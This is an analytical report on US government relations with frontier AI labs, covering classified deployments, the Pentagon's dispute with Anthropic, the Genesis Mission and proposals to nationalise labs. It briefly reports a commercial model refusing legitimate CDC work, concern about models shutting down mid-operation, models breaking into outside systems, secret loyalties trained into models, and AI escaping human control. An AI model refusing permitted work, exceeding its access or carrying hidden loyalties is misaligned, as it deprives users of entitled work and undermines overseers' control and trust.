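The possibility of independent discovery weakens the case for the pause more than the case for secrecy. Secrecy slows down anyone who would otherwise copy the method, but pausing research at three American companies does not slow down a fourth lab working independently. The pause also makes it less likely that a company willing to warn the public will make the discovery first. The companies made a similar point when they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

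### From a pause to lasting rules

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown companies proposals that would go further. Industry staff doing sensitive cryptography work would need security clearances, the agency would see significant findings first, and commercial users would be limited in how they could search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

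The first-look rule has a reasonable purpose, because somebody has to coordinate the warnings and the NSA has the experts to judge how serious a finding is. But the agency also breaks codes, so a new attack could be useful to it for as long as other people keep using the weak algorithm. The government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws that its agencies find. Soghoian thinks it is tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it applies to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the national-security agencies to take part in such decisions. Without them, the NSA could delay a warning and the public would have no way of knowing.

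*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts argue the controls would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Mowshowitz disagrees, and thinks that in practice the government can largely suppress this kind of work. He may be right about a few American companies that need enormous data centres and good relations with Washington, but the government has less control over foreign labs and over mathematicians who can download a capable open-weight model.

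Grubbs fears that the rules would give the NSA the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times since the 1970s. Colleagues already tell him that commercial models refuse their requests, including some the models would have helped with weeks earlier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has suggested going further and reserving certain dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories. A company could then build a model capable of such work but have to leave the work to the state.

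## Classified work and partnerships between labs and the state

Frontier labs already work with the US government on secret and sensitive projects. In most of the known arrangements, officials use a finished commercial model and the company continues its own research. Two newer programmes go further. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, brings AI companies into the national laboratories. Under National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, the government offers frontier labs help in protecting themselves.

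### Commercial models on classified networks

A company can supply a copy of its model for the government to run on secure computers. The most detailed public description of this is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms.

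Anthropic hands the model to the department or to one of its main contractors. The department and its cloud providers then test the model, without Anthropic supervising, before anyone uses it for real work. After that, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off. To update the model, the company has to train a complete replacement, which the department tests again. (The court took most of these technical details from Anthropic's own declarations, which the government did not rebut.)

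Claude Gov also has weaker safeguards than the commercial version. The commercial version can step in when a user asks for something harmful, while Claude Gov only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't read. Government customers have good reason to want a separate version. In 2025, the commercial Claude used by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

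In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work. Anthropic keeps its model under this agreement but learns little from how the government uses it, because it receives only the feedback that officials choose to give. It can presumably use general feedback to improve its commercial models.

### Joint testing with classified data

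Testing brings labs and the government closer together, because it requires both the lab's model and the government's classified information. The main example is the NSA's classified benchmark for unreleased models. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) includes plans for standard methods of testing AI for national-security use and for an "AI test range". It also suggests joint exercises in which officials and company staff attack a model.

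Some tests of AI models require classified data. To find out whether a model can help someone design a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which answers are right, and that information is restricted. Without it, a lab's own researchers could read the model's answers and not be able to tell how dangerous they are.

The lab still owns the model, and the government builds the tests. After the June restrictions, Anthropic promised to provide staff and computing power. Officials decide how much of the results to share. A company that learns of a weakness can probably fix it and sell the improved model, but it may not be able to tell customers what it fixed if the explanation would reveal the test.

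### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, a project to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the project to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and companies' AI on one platform to train scientific models and automate experiments.

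The government and the companies share the cost. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts the Genesis Mission at $5 billion across several agencies. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that eleven companies have promised another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia, $500 million from its rival AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Credits probably cost a company less than their face value, and they get scientists used to its products. Companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 team awards. By October the portfolio had grown to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

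Companies may want the national laboratories' data more than the awards. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that AI developers are running short of good training data, while the laboratories have decades of scientific records. The laboratories' supercomputers can also create new data by simulating nuclear reactions or the decay of materials in detail that nobody else can match. A company that could train its commercial models on this material would have data its competitors could not collect from the internet.

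The founding order doesn't settle whether a company may do that. It requires the Energy Secretary to write agreements on using data and sharing models, and to set policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation. The department must also report on commercialisation every year, which implies that companies will sell some of the results. Anyone who uses the data must pass vetting and comply with the classification and export rules.

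Much of Genesis is open science. Japan joined as its first foreign partner, in an arrangement that the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes as strategic. But some of the laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, and under Memorandum 11 the Energy Department must also use Genesis to develop AI for national-security missions. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer for national-security research. CSIS warns that a hacker seeking only a company's AI secrets could appear to be spying on nuclear systems, which might lead the United States to respond much more harshly.

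### Help with securing the labs

Memorandum 11 also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, by 3 October 2026, to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships could include intelligence about threats, checks on staff, security for data centres and joint research on protections that companies could not develop alone. Companies could also get technical support like that given to weapons makers.

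The memorandum covers the company's buildings and workforce but not its models or sales, whereas the other arrangements mostly concern a model or a project. A lab that asks officials to help vet its staff gives them some influence over whom it employs. The memorandum does not specify who would pay for better-protected data centres, or what officials may do with what they learn inside a lab.

| Arrangement | Who owns the model | Who pays | Who sees the results | Can the company sell what it learns? |
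|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on a classified network | The company | The agency | The agency | Probably, but it learns little |
| Joint testing | The company | Both | Officials, who choose what to share | It can sell a repaired model, but probably not reveal the tests |
| Genesis Mission | The company for its existing models; Energy Department policy decides for new ones | Both | Vetted users, under data rules | In some cases, on terms the department sets |
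| Security partnerships | The company | Not specified | Not specified | No stated limit |

### What classified work requires

Before a company can do classified work, the government has to clear both the company and the people who will do the work. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before the Pentagon's security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. A frontier lab may release several generations of models in that time.

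Each employee on classified work also needs a personal clearance, and with rare exceptions only US citizens can get one. This is stricter than export control. A researcher from India with a green card could legally work on an export-controlled model but could not normally join a classified project. A lab that recruits worldwide may therefore have to exclude some of the people who know the model best from classified work.

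Cleared staff have to do classified work in approved rooms, on computers with no connection to the company's ordinary network, so they can't post a puzzling result in the company chat and ask who has seen it before. If they want to publish something related to the work, the government normally reviews it first.

These rules can stop a lab's cleared staff from telling their colleagues exactly what needs fixing. Suppose a model fails a classified test because it reveals a step in making a weapon. The cleared engineers know which question it answered and why the answer matters. If the researcher who designed the safeguard is a foreign citizen, they can tell her only that it needs to be stricter in some broad area. She might then block many harmless chemistry questions and still miss the dangerous step.

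In the known arrangements, finished models pass from public to classified use, and little moves the other way. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to change how they buy AI so that national-security staff can use what the public can. The classified side was evidently behind, at least in the models available to most of its staff.

This could change if labs began doing their most sensitive research in secret. The NSA's reported proposal to require clearances for some cryptography researchers would create a small group whose findings were unknown to their colleagues. Someone outside that group could then make the same discovery and publish it without realising it was sensitive.

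### What security rules cost firms

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the policy institute RAND studied seven American systems that require firms to follow security standards, in fields such as nuclear energy, chemicals and health care. The overseers of these systems had concluded that market pressure alone would not produce enough protection. The researchers used these cases and expert interviews to design several options for AI and compare how much each would burden the industry.

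Compulsory government standards would cost firms most. A high-risk developer would register its models, submit a security plan and quarterly risk reports, and accept inspections and test break-ins by the government. A regulator could suspend its operations. RAND considers this the best option for defending against foreign states, but warns that very strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out.

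A second option, like facility clearances, would apply only to companies that want to sell to the government. It would be less of a burden because firms could decline, but it would also provide less protection because strict requirements might lead some firms to forgo federal business. Small firms would probably drop out first, since an 18-month wait costs about the same whether a company expects $2 million or $200 million in government sales.

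The security partnerships in Memorandum 11 closely resemble RAND's loosest option, voluntary cooperation between companies and the government. RAND gives this option its lowest security rating because each firm decides how much to do. The partnerships should therefore be cheap for the labs, but officials can't count on them to keep Chinese intelligence away from every important model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

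For about two years, the Pentagon accepted limits on how it could use Claude. In autumn 2025 it wanted to put the model on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions, and by January its military policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It refused to drop its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

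Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without limits. The threats contradict each other, since Hegseth could not consistently call the company too dangerous to use while treating it as essential.

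Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Congress had created the designation so that the Pentagon could exclude suppliers when an adversary might sabotage its systems. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo calling Anthropic "hostile", emailed Amodei about a new contract and told him "we are very close here".

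Hegseth's ban on contractors put far more of Anthropic's business at risk than just its sales to the Pentagon. A bank or software company with one military contract might have had to stop using Claude everywhere. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the dispute, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue if they remained in force.

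### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, and on 27 August she ruled against the government. She struck down one of the designations, along with the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, and found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect. According to Lin, this left only the government's claim that it could not "trust" the company.

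Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

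The majority's concern makes more sense if it is about training rather than a hidden off switch. Anthropic can't access a deployed model, but it could train one before delivery to refuse certain tasks, and the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show that a model can turn down legitimate government work. But the Pentagon tests each model first, and a model from any other lab could have the same fault. The risk of such refusals is a good reason to test carefully or buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to label one company a security risk.

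Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That concern supports the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, which Lin also recognised, but it doesn't justify stopping a contractor from using Claude for its payroll.

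Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its supply chain but stop it from cutting the company off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated work. Neither dispute is over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's decision. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

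### Who sets the terms

Trump signed Memorandum 11 on 5 June, while both cases were pending. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Fudan University cites an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that links the clause to the Anthropic dispute.

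Anthropic seems to have already met the technical part of this requirement, because it could not switch off or change a deployed model. Its two limits existed only in writing, and it could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed them. The January order on "any lawful use" addresses such limits more directly. A lab that wants new military business now has to accept the government's terms or hope for an exception.

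A lab's bargaining power probably depends on whether the government can get something similar elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal around the time of the ban. By April Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which no competitor could match at hacking, and the government was asking for access even though it had blacklisted the company. Anthropic will lose that advantage once another lab catches up.

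### How much research has moved

There is little public evidence that frontier capabilities research has moved into classified settings. Claude Gov, for example, is a version of a commercial product. Memorandum 11 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and lets them build their own where a commercial product would not meet mission or security needs. The labs still decide what to train next and fund it mainly with money from customers and investors.

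Genesis comes closer to moving research because it trains new models, but these are for scientific fields such as fusion and materials. Congress also gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop "transformational" AI models with industry. CSIS notes that the law calls for self-improving models, which would use discoveries at the national laboratories to train later versions. This would be capabilities research, but the sums are small for a frontier lab. Even the full $5 billion for Genesis is less than one per cent of the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to computing, though the two figures cover different periods.

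The code-breaking research is the best-documented exception, because the NSA's reported requests affected the research itself. The work still took place inside the companies, on models they had paid to build.

Memorandum 11 called for a classified annex by early September, and the public can't see what the annex requires of the labs. A frontier training run inside a government facility would be hard to hide completely because it would need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But ten cleared researchers could adapt an existing model with classified data using far less of both, and outsiders might never hear of it.

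## Proposals for one state-run AI project

Some people want the government to go well beyond contracts and testing and bring frontier AI development into a single national project. They are usually concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at every kind of mental work. They think the first country to control AGI could gain a decisive military advantage, and that a private company should not be in charge of it. Nationalisation means transferring ownership or effective control of a company to the state, so a government could nationalise a lab without buying any shares.

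### A merged contractor

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a state-run AI project in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He predicted that alarming AI demonstrations would frighten US officials around 2026 or 2027, and that a government project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks).

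Aschenbrenner thinks the government would be more likely to form a joint venture with the labs and the big cloud companies than to employ the researchers directly. The venture would deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Investors could keep their shares, but the government would set the research programme and pay for most of it.

The first half of this forecast has held up well. Aschenbrenner listed autonomous hacking of critical systems among the demonstrations that might alarm officials, and Mythos Preview had roughly that effect in April 2026. The labs have not merged and still compete for customers, staff and chips. He gave them until 2028, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

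He also calls the project inevitable, which is harder to defend. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, points out in an appendix that rising training costs favour fewer labs but not necessarily one. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs. The government can also get much of what it wants through contracts and partnerships.

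A reader's comment on the blog post *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defends Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. It argues that building a bomb required one difficult step that a state could control, enriching uranium, and that the huge computing cluster needed for frontier training may play the same role in AI. Electricity, aerospace and the internet had no such step. This is a good reason to think a state could take control of frontier AI, but it is not much evidence that one will.

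The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a government advisory body, made a similar proposal in 2024. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, and all twelve members voted for the report. The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch money and the power to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also asked Congress to have the Defense Secretary give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest priority under the Defense Production Act.

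Neither measure would change who owns a lab. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. The DX rating would still affect the market because commercial buyers of the same chips would have to wait. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who spoke in favor of the plan, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military and could expect some of the contracts.

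By 2026 the commission was paying more attention to Chinese products, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's AI industry. According to *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (若水, 2026), the report's main AI proposals are independent security checks on Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses and a rule that companies exporting advanced chips to China must show they are not using up capacity that the United States needs.

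### Shares for the government

On 5 June 2026, the day he signed Memorandum 11, President Trump told reporters that he liked the idea of the public owning part of the AI companies. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders had gone much further, proposing that the government own half of each large AI company.

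A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) says OpenAI's Sam Altman also suggested that every leading AI company give the same share to US sovereign funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion. No frontier lab appears to have handed over any shares since.

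A 5% stake would give officials little control unless it came with special rights, because other shareholders could outvote them on everything. The US government's "golden share" in US Steel, for example, lets it veto certain company decisions. A similar share in OpenAI, with a veto over model releases, would give officials far more power than 20% of the ordinary stock.

An ordinary stake would not protect a model from spies or slow a risky training run. It would also give the government a reason to want the company to make money. If the NSA delayed a model, the Treasury's shares might lose value, and officials might be tempted to be more lenient with a lab the government partly owned than with its competitors. Altman's version would treat the big labs equally, though a start-up without a government shareholder might still be at a disadvantage.

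Critics doubt that government stakes in AI labs are mainly meant to benefit the public. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), thinks Trump is demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. Both could be right, and a government that owns part of a lab does have more reason to rescue it.

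### Taking the companies outright

Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants full public ownership of AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs who threaten people's jobs and freedom. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, or at most "$20 and bus fare". He sees nationalization as a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act to carry it out.

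Ackerman's evidence includes a draft bill promoted by Anthropic. By his account, it would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He describes this as permission to hurt up to 50 people, which is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product in advance does not excuse harm below it. His point about who is writing the rules is better, since a company that stands to lose money from a low threshold should not choose it.

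His legal route looks very weak. The act's powers over orders and scarce goods fall well short of taking over a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not keep the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had not given him that power. A new law could grant it, but the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation for the owners. One of Ackerman's readers pointed out to him that France paid its industrialists large sums for the nationalisations of the 1980s.

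### Control without ownership

The state can also leave ownership of the labs unchanged and add rules until a lab needs permission for most of its important decisions. The export letters and model reviews of 2026 were steps in this direction, though much of the system still depends on the companies' cooperation. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, the same month the largest labs signed their safety accord with Trump.

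Forethought mentions a stronger version, in which a central body would have to approve the training of any significantly more capable model. Officials would then control the most important research decisions at every lab, while the companies would remain separate and keep selling their products.

Buchanan and Collins instead propose an exchange between the government and AI companies. The government would provide things that companies cannot easily get, such as protection from foreign spies and faster approval for power plants. In return, the companies would help the government understand and use AI. On the need for power, Buchanan and Collins cite Anthropic's estimate that American AI would require 50 gigawatts of new electricity by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Their proposal is the least disruptive, but it leaves the companies free to race each other.

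Adam Thierer opposes nearly all of this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and thinks both would put officials in charge of choices that markets make better. He would use broad taxes if the public should share in AI's profits, and handle the dangers with rules that apply to everyone. A tax would raise money without making the government part-owner of companies it regulates.

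### Theft

Aschenbrenner's main argument for a government project is security. He thinks no private company could stop China's intelligence service from stealing model weights if the service made that its top priority. He would have the government protect data centres and severely restrict researchers, including by monitoring them constantly and limiting their freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes every American frontier lab as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning infiltrated by the Chinese Communist Party. The publicly known thefts do not establish so broad a claim, though successful spying would not appear in the public record.

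One project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. Forethought argues that the project would be a more attractive target, and that China might attack earlier and harder. If the project grew larger than the separate labs combined, it would have more staff to bribe and more buildings to break into. It could be well protected against criminals and small states but little safer from China than the separate labs are, because China has the resources to keep trying.

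Officials could also require strong security at several private labs, so the fear of theft doesn't by itself justify a merger. The restrictions Aschenbrenner describes would also reduce the number of researchers who could work on the project. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of AI research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70% of top US-based AI researchers were born abroad. Many will have since become citizens, but security clearance requirements would still exclude others.

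### Racing at home and abroad

Separate labs have a reason to hurry because the first to release a better model wins customers. A single project could stop to investigate a strange test result without the risk that a domestic competitor would overtake it. Aschenbrenner describes this as the ability to "spend some of our lead" on safety.

Merging the labs would not remove all the competitive pressure, since teams inside a large organisation also compete. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Labs examine each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and customers may choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI joined Anthropic in September in pledging to slow development, and that it paused training of its most capable models. Labs can evidently slow down without merging, though OpenAI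 did so when the industry was under unusual pressure, after models had broken into outside systems.

Merging American AI labs into one project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling American chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could later use to slow down. But China might respond by merging its own labs, perhaps faster and more efficiently. Forethought adds that China might try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if Congress had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to beat China, a president would find it very hard to announce a six-month pause.

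*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who formerly ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that saw a rival about to gain permanent dominance would sabotage the rival's AI project, first with spying and cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. An AI Manhattan Project would be especially provocative, because its data centres would be visible to satellites and everyone would know their purpose.

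A private lab close to superintelligence would threaten rivals as much as a state project would, so keeping the labs separate would not remove the danger of sabotage. Rivals might not realise in time how close a private lab was, though, and a government might protect its buildings better than a company would. The sabotage argument is most convincing against an announced race to AGI like the one the commission proposed in 2024. It is weaker against a merger of the labs that a government carried out mainly for security and combined with talks with China.

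### Who would hold the power

Aschenbrenner and Forethought both worry that a very small group could gain control of extremely powerful AI, but they disagree about who that group would be. Aschenbrenner fears company executives, because he thinks the head of a private lab with superintelligence could have the power to overthrow the government. He notes that the labs' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them, while elected governments have courts, a constitution and soldiers who refuse illegal orders. He also points out that private companies are not given nuclear weapons as a check on the government's.

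Forethought worries that a merged project would be easier to abuse. When there are several labs, experts outside each one understand the technology well enough to notice abuse and have a commercial reason to expose it. If one project had the only advanced models, its leaders could more easily keep the best versions for themselves or train them to have secret loyalties. The project would also work closely with the president, so the government would be a less independent check on it. Congress could impose safeguards, but officials could later drop them, whereas a company would still lose customers if it stopped selling good products.

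Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports Forethought on this point, because the company could refuse the military's terms and then go to court, while a state-owned lab could do neither. Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm the project's main officials, partly because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. Senators would then know who ran the project, but they would need regular access to its work to know what those officials were doing.

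On balance, Forethought thinks a merger would probably be harmful because it would concentrate power, though its researchers stress their uncertainty. Their conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10%, lower than many people in the field put it. Someone who thought that catastrophe much more likely could accept their analysis and still prefer one project, if it made a pause easier.

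### Safety work behind closed doors

Aschenbrenner also wants the government in charge because he distrusts the judgement of the labs, which are start-ups with ordinary commercial incentives, and thinks normal regulation would be too slow. He imagines officials learning that safety test results are ambiguous just as China is catching up, and having to decide within days whether to delay the next training run by three months. He admits he isn't confident a government project would handle this competently, but he believes the alternative is worse.

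A secret project might have better information for such a decision, because it could use classified intelligence about China and classified weapons data. But it would lose most of its outside critics. Outsiders found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and other outsiders disputed how serious it was. In a closed project, the person judging a safety test might work for the person who wanted to continue training. Assessors with security clearances and their own budget could reduce this problem, but they would still have fewer models to compare and fewer colleagues to argue with.

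### Fewer attempts at new ideas

Thierer describes a market as a discovery process. Many companies try different ideas, customers reject most of them, and nobody has to know in advance which will work. If the government owned AI systems, officials would have to decide which technical approaches to fund and which uses were valuable. This would do the most harm in ordinary commercial uses of AI, where a small company may find something that no planner would have thought of. It would matter less for a single enormous training run, which few companies can afford.

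Aschenbrenner expects private companies to take over the civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed. His main example is Boeing, which built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner.

One weakness of the Boeing comparison is that a company that buys a very good coding model may also get a very good hacking model, while an airline that buys a 707 does not get a bomber. Officials could therefore keep deciding that the product was too dangerous to sell. Aschenbrenner gives no test for when the dangerous period would be over.

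### What it would cost

Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* what a national project could train by the end of 2027 if it pooled the private sector's AI chips and spent as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak. Matching Apollo's peak share would take $244 billion a year.

Their calculation assumes three years of spending at that level, with 80% of the money going on chips and each year's chips offering 30% more computing per dollar:

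0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 22 billion operations per second per dollar ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second

Berg and Ho then assume that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles the rate, which gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second estimate, based on Nvidia's expected sales in the United States, gives 3 × 10^29. They settle on roughly 2 × 10^29, about 10,000 times as much computing as OpenAI used to train GPT-4 and 500 times as much as the largest training run known in mid-2025.

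Electricity would probably not be the limit. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, but companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. Very large training runs also need months of smaller experiments first. The target date of the end of 2027 now looks too early, because a project that started in December 2026 would have only about 13 months for three years of spending.

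The two estimates are close because private buyers were already on course to spend about as much as a new Apollo programme. Much of a national project's budget would therefore replace private money. The project's main technical advantage would come from putting the chips in one place. Berg and Ho think this alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

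The table compares the sums. Berg and Ho's figures imply a US economy of about $30.5 trillion, and the shares use that number throughout.

| Item | Cost | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project in its peak year | $122 billion in today's terms | 0.4% |
| Apollo-era NASA in its peak year | $244 billion in today's terms | 0.8% |
| Projected private spending on AI hardware in the US | About $230 billion a year | 0.75% |
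| Anthropic's computing commitments | About $800 billion over several years | 2.6% |
| All of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $852 billion, paid once | 2.8% |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion, paid once | 0.14% |

Buying OpenAI at that valuation would cost as much as three and a half years of the Apollo program at peak spending, and the government would then have to pay for the research.

Customers currently pay for much of the computing used for frontier AI. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its computing costs. If a state project stopped selling access, it would lose that revenue and still have to buy chips for research, though it would save some money by no longer needing chips to answer customers' requests.

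Suppose Anthropic's $800 billion in commitments covers five years and half of the computing is for customers. Both numbers are guesses, but they show the scale. The commitments would come to $160 billion a year, and a state that closed the commercial business would still need at least $80 billion a year for research computing. That is two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy, for one lab, before salaries. The state would save the other $80 billion only if suppliers agreed to cancel their contracts. Ackerman's $20 would remove the shareholders, but the cloud companies and chipmakers would still expect payment.

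A merged contractor on the scale Aschenbrenner envisions would cost far more. He expects a trillion-dollar computing cluster, which would be about four times the Apollo programme's peak if the government paid for it in a single year. A government paying that much would have a strong reason to keep selling AI to the public.

### What the public could still buy

The effect on customers depends more on who controls the newest models than on who owns the shares.

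| Form of control | Who pays for the research | Who chooses what to train | What the public could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ownership | Taxpayers, plus customers if sales continue | The state | Whatever the state decides to release |
| Part ownership | Customers and investors | The company, unless the state's shares carry vetoes | Much the same products as now |
| Merged contractor | Mostly the government | The government, as main customer | Older models or licensed versions at first |
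| Control by regulation | Customers and investors | The company, within official limits | Current products, sometimes late or restricted |

Older models would be the simplest thing for a closed project to release. Aschenbrenner expects models a couple of years behind the frontier to be openly available, and thinks this would spread the benefits widely. Models improve a lot in two years, however. Mythos Preview could do hacking work that no model had managed a year earlier. A lab selling two-year-old models might also have to compete with better open-weight models that customers could download for free.

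Licensing the project's models would preserve more of the market. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Customers would get a choice of prices and specialised products, but every seller would depend on the same supplier, and a fault in the original model could affect all of them. Officials would also have to be confident that the companies could not restore dangerous abilities when adapting the models.

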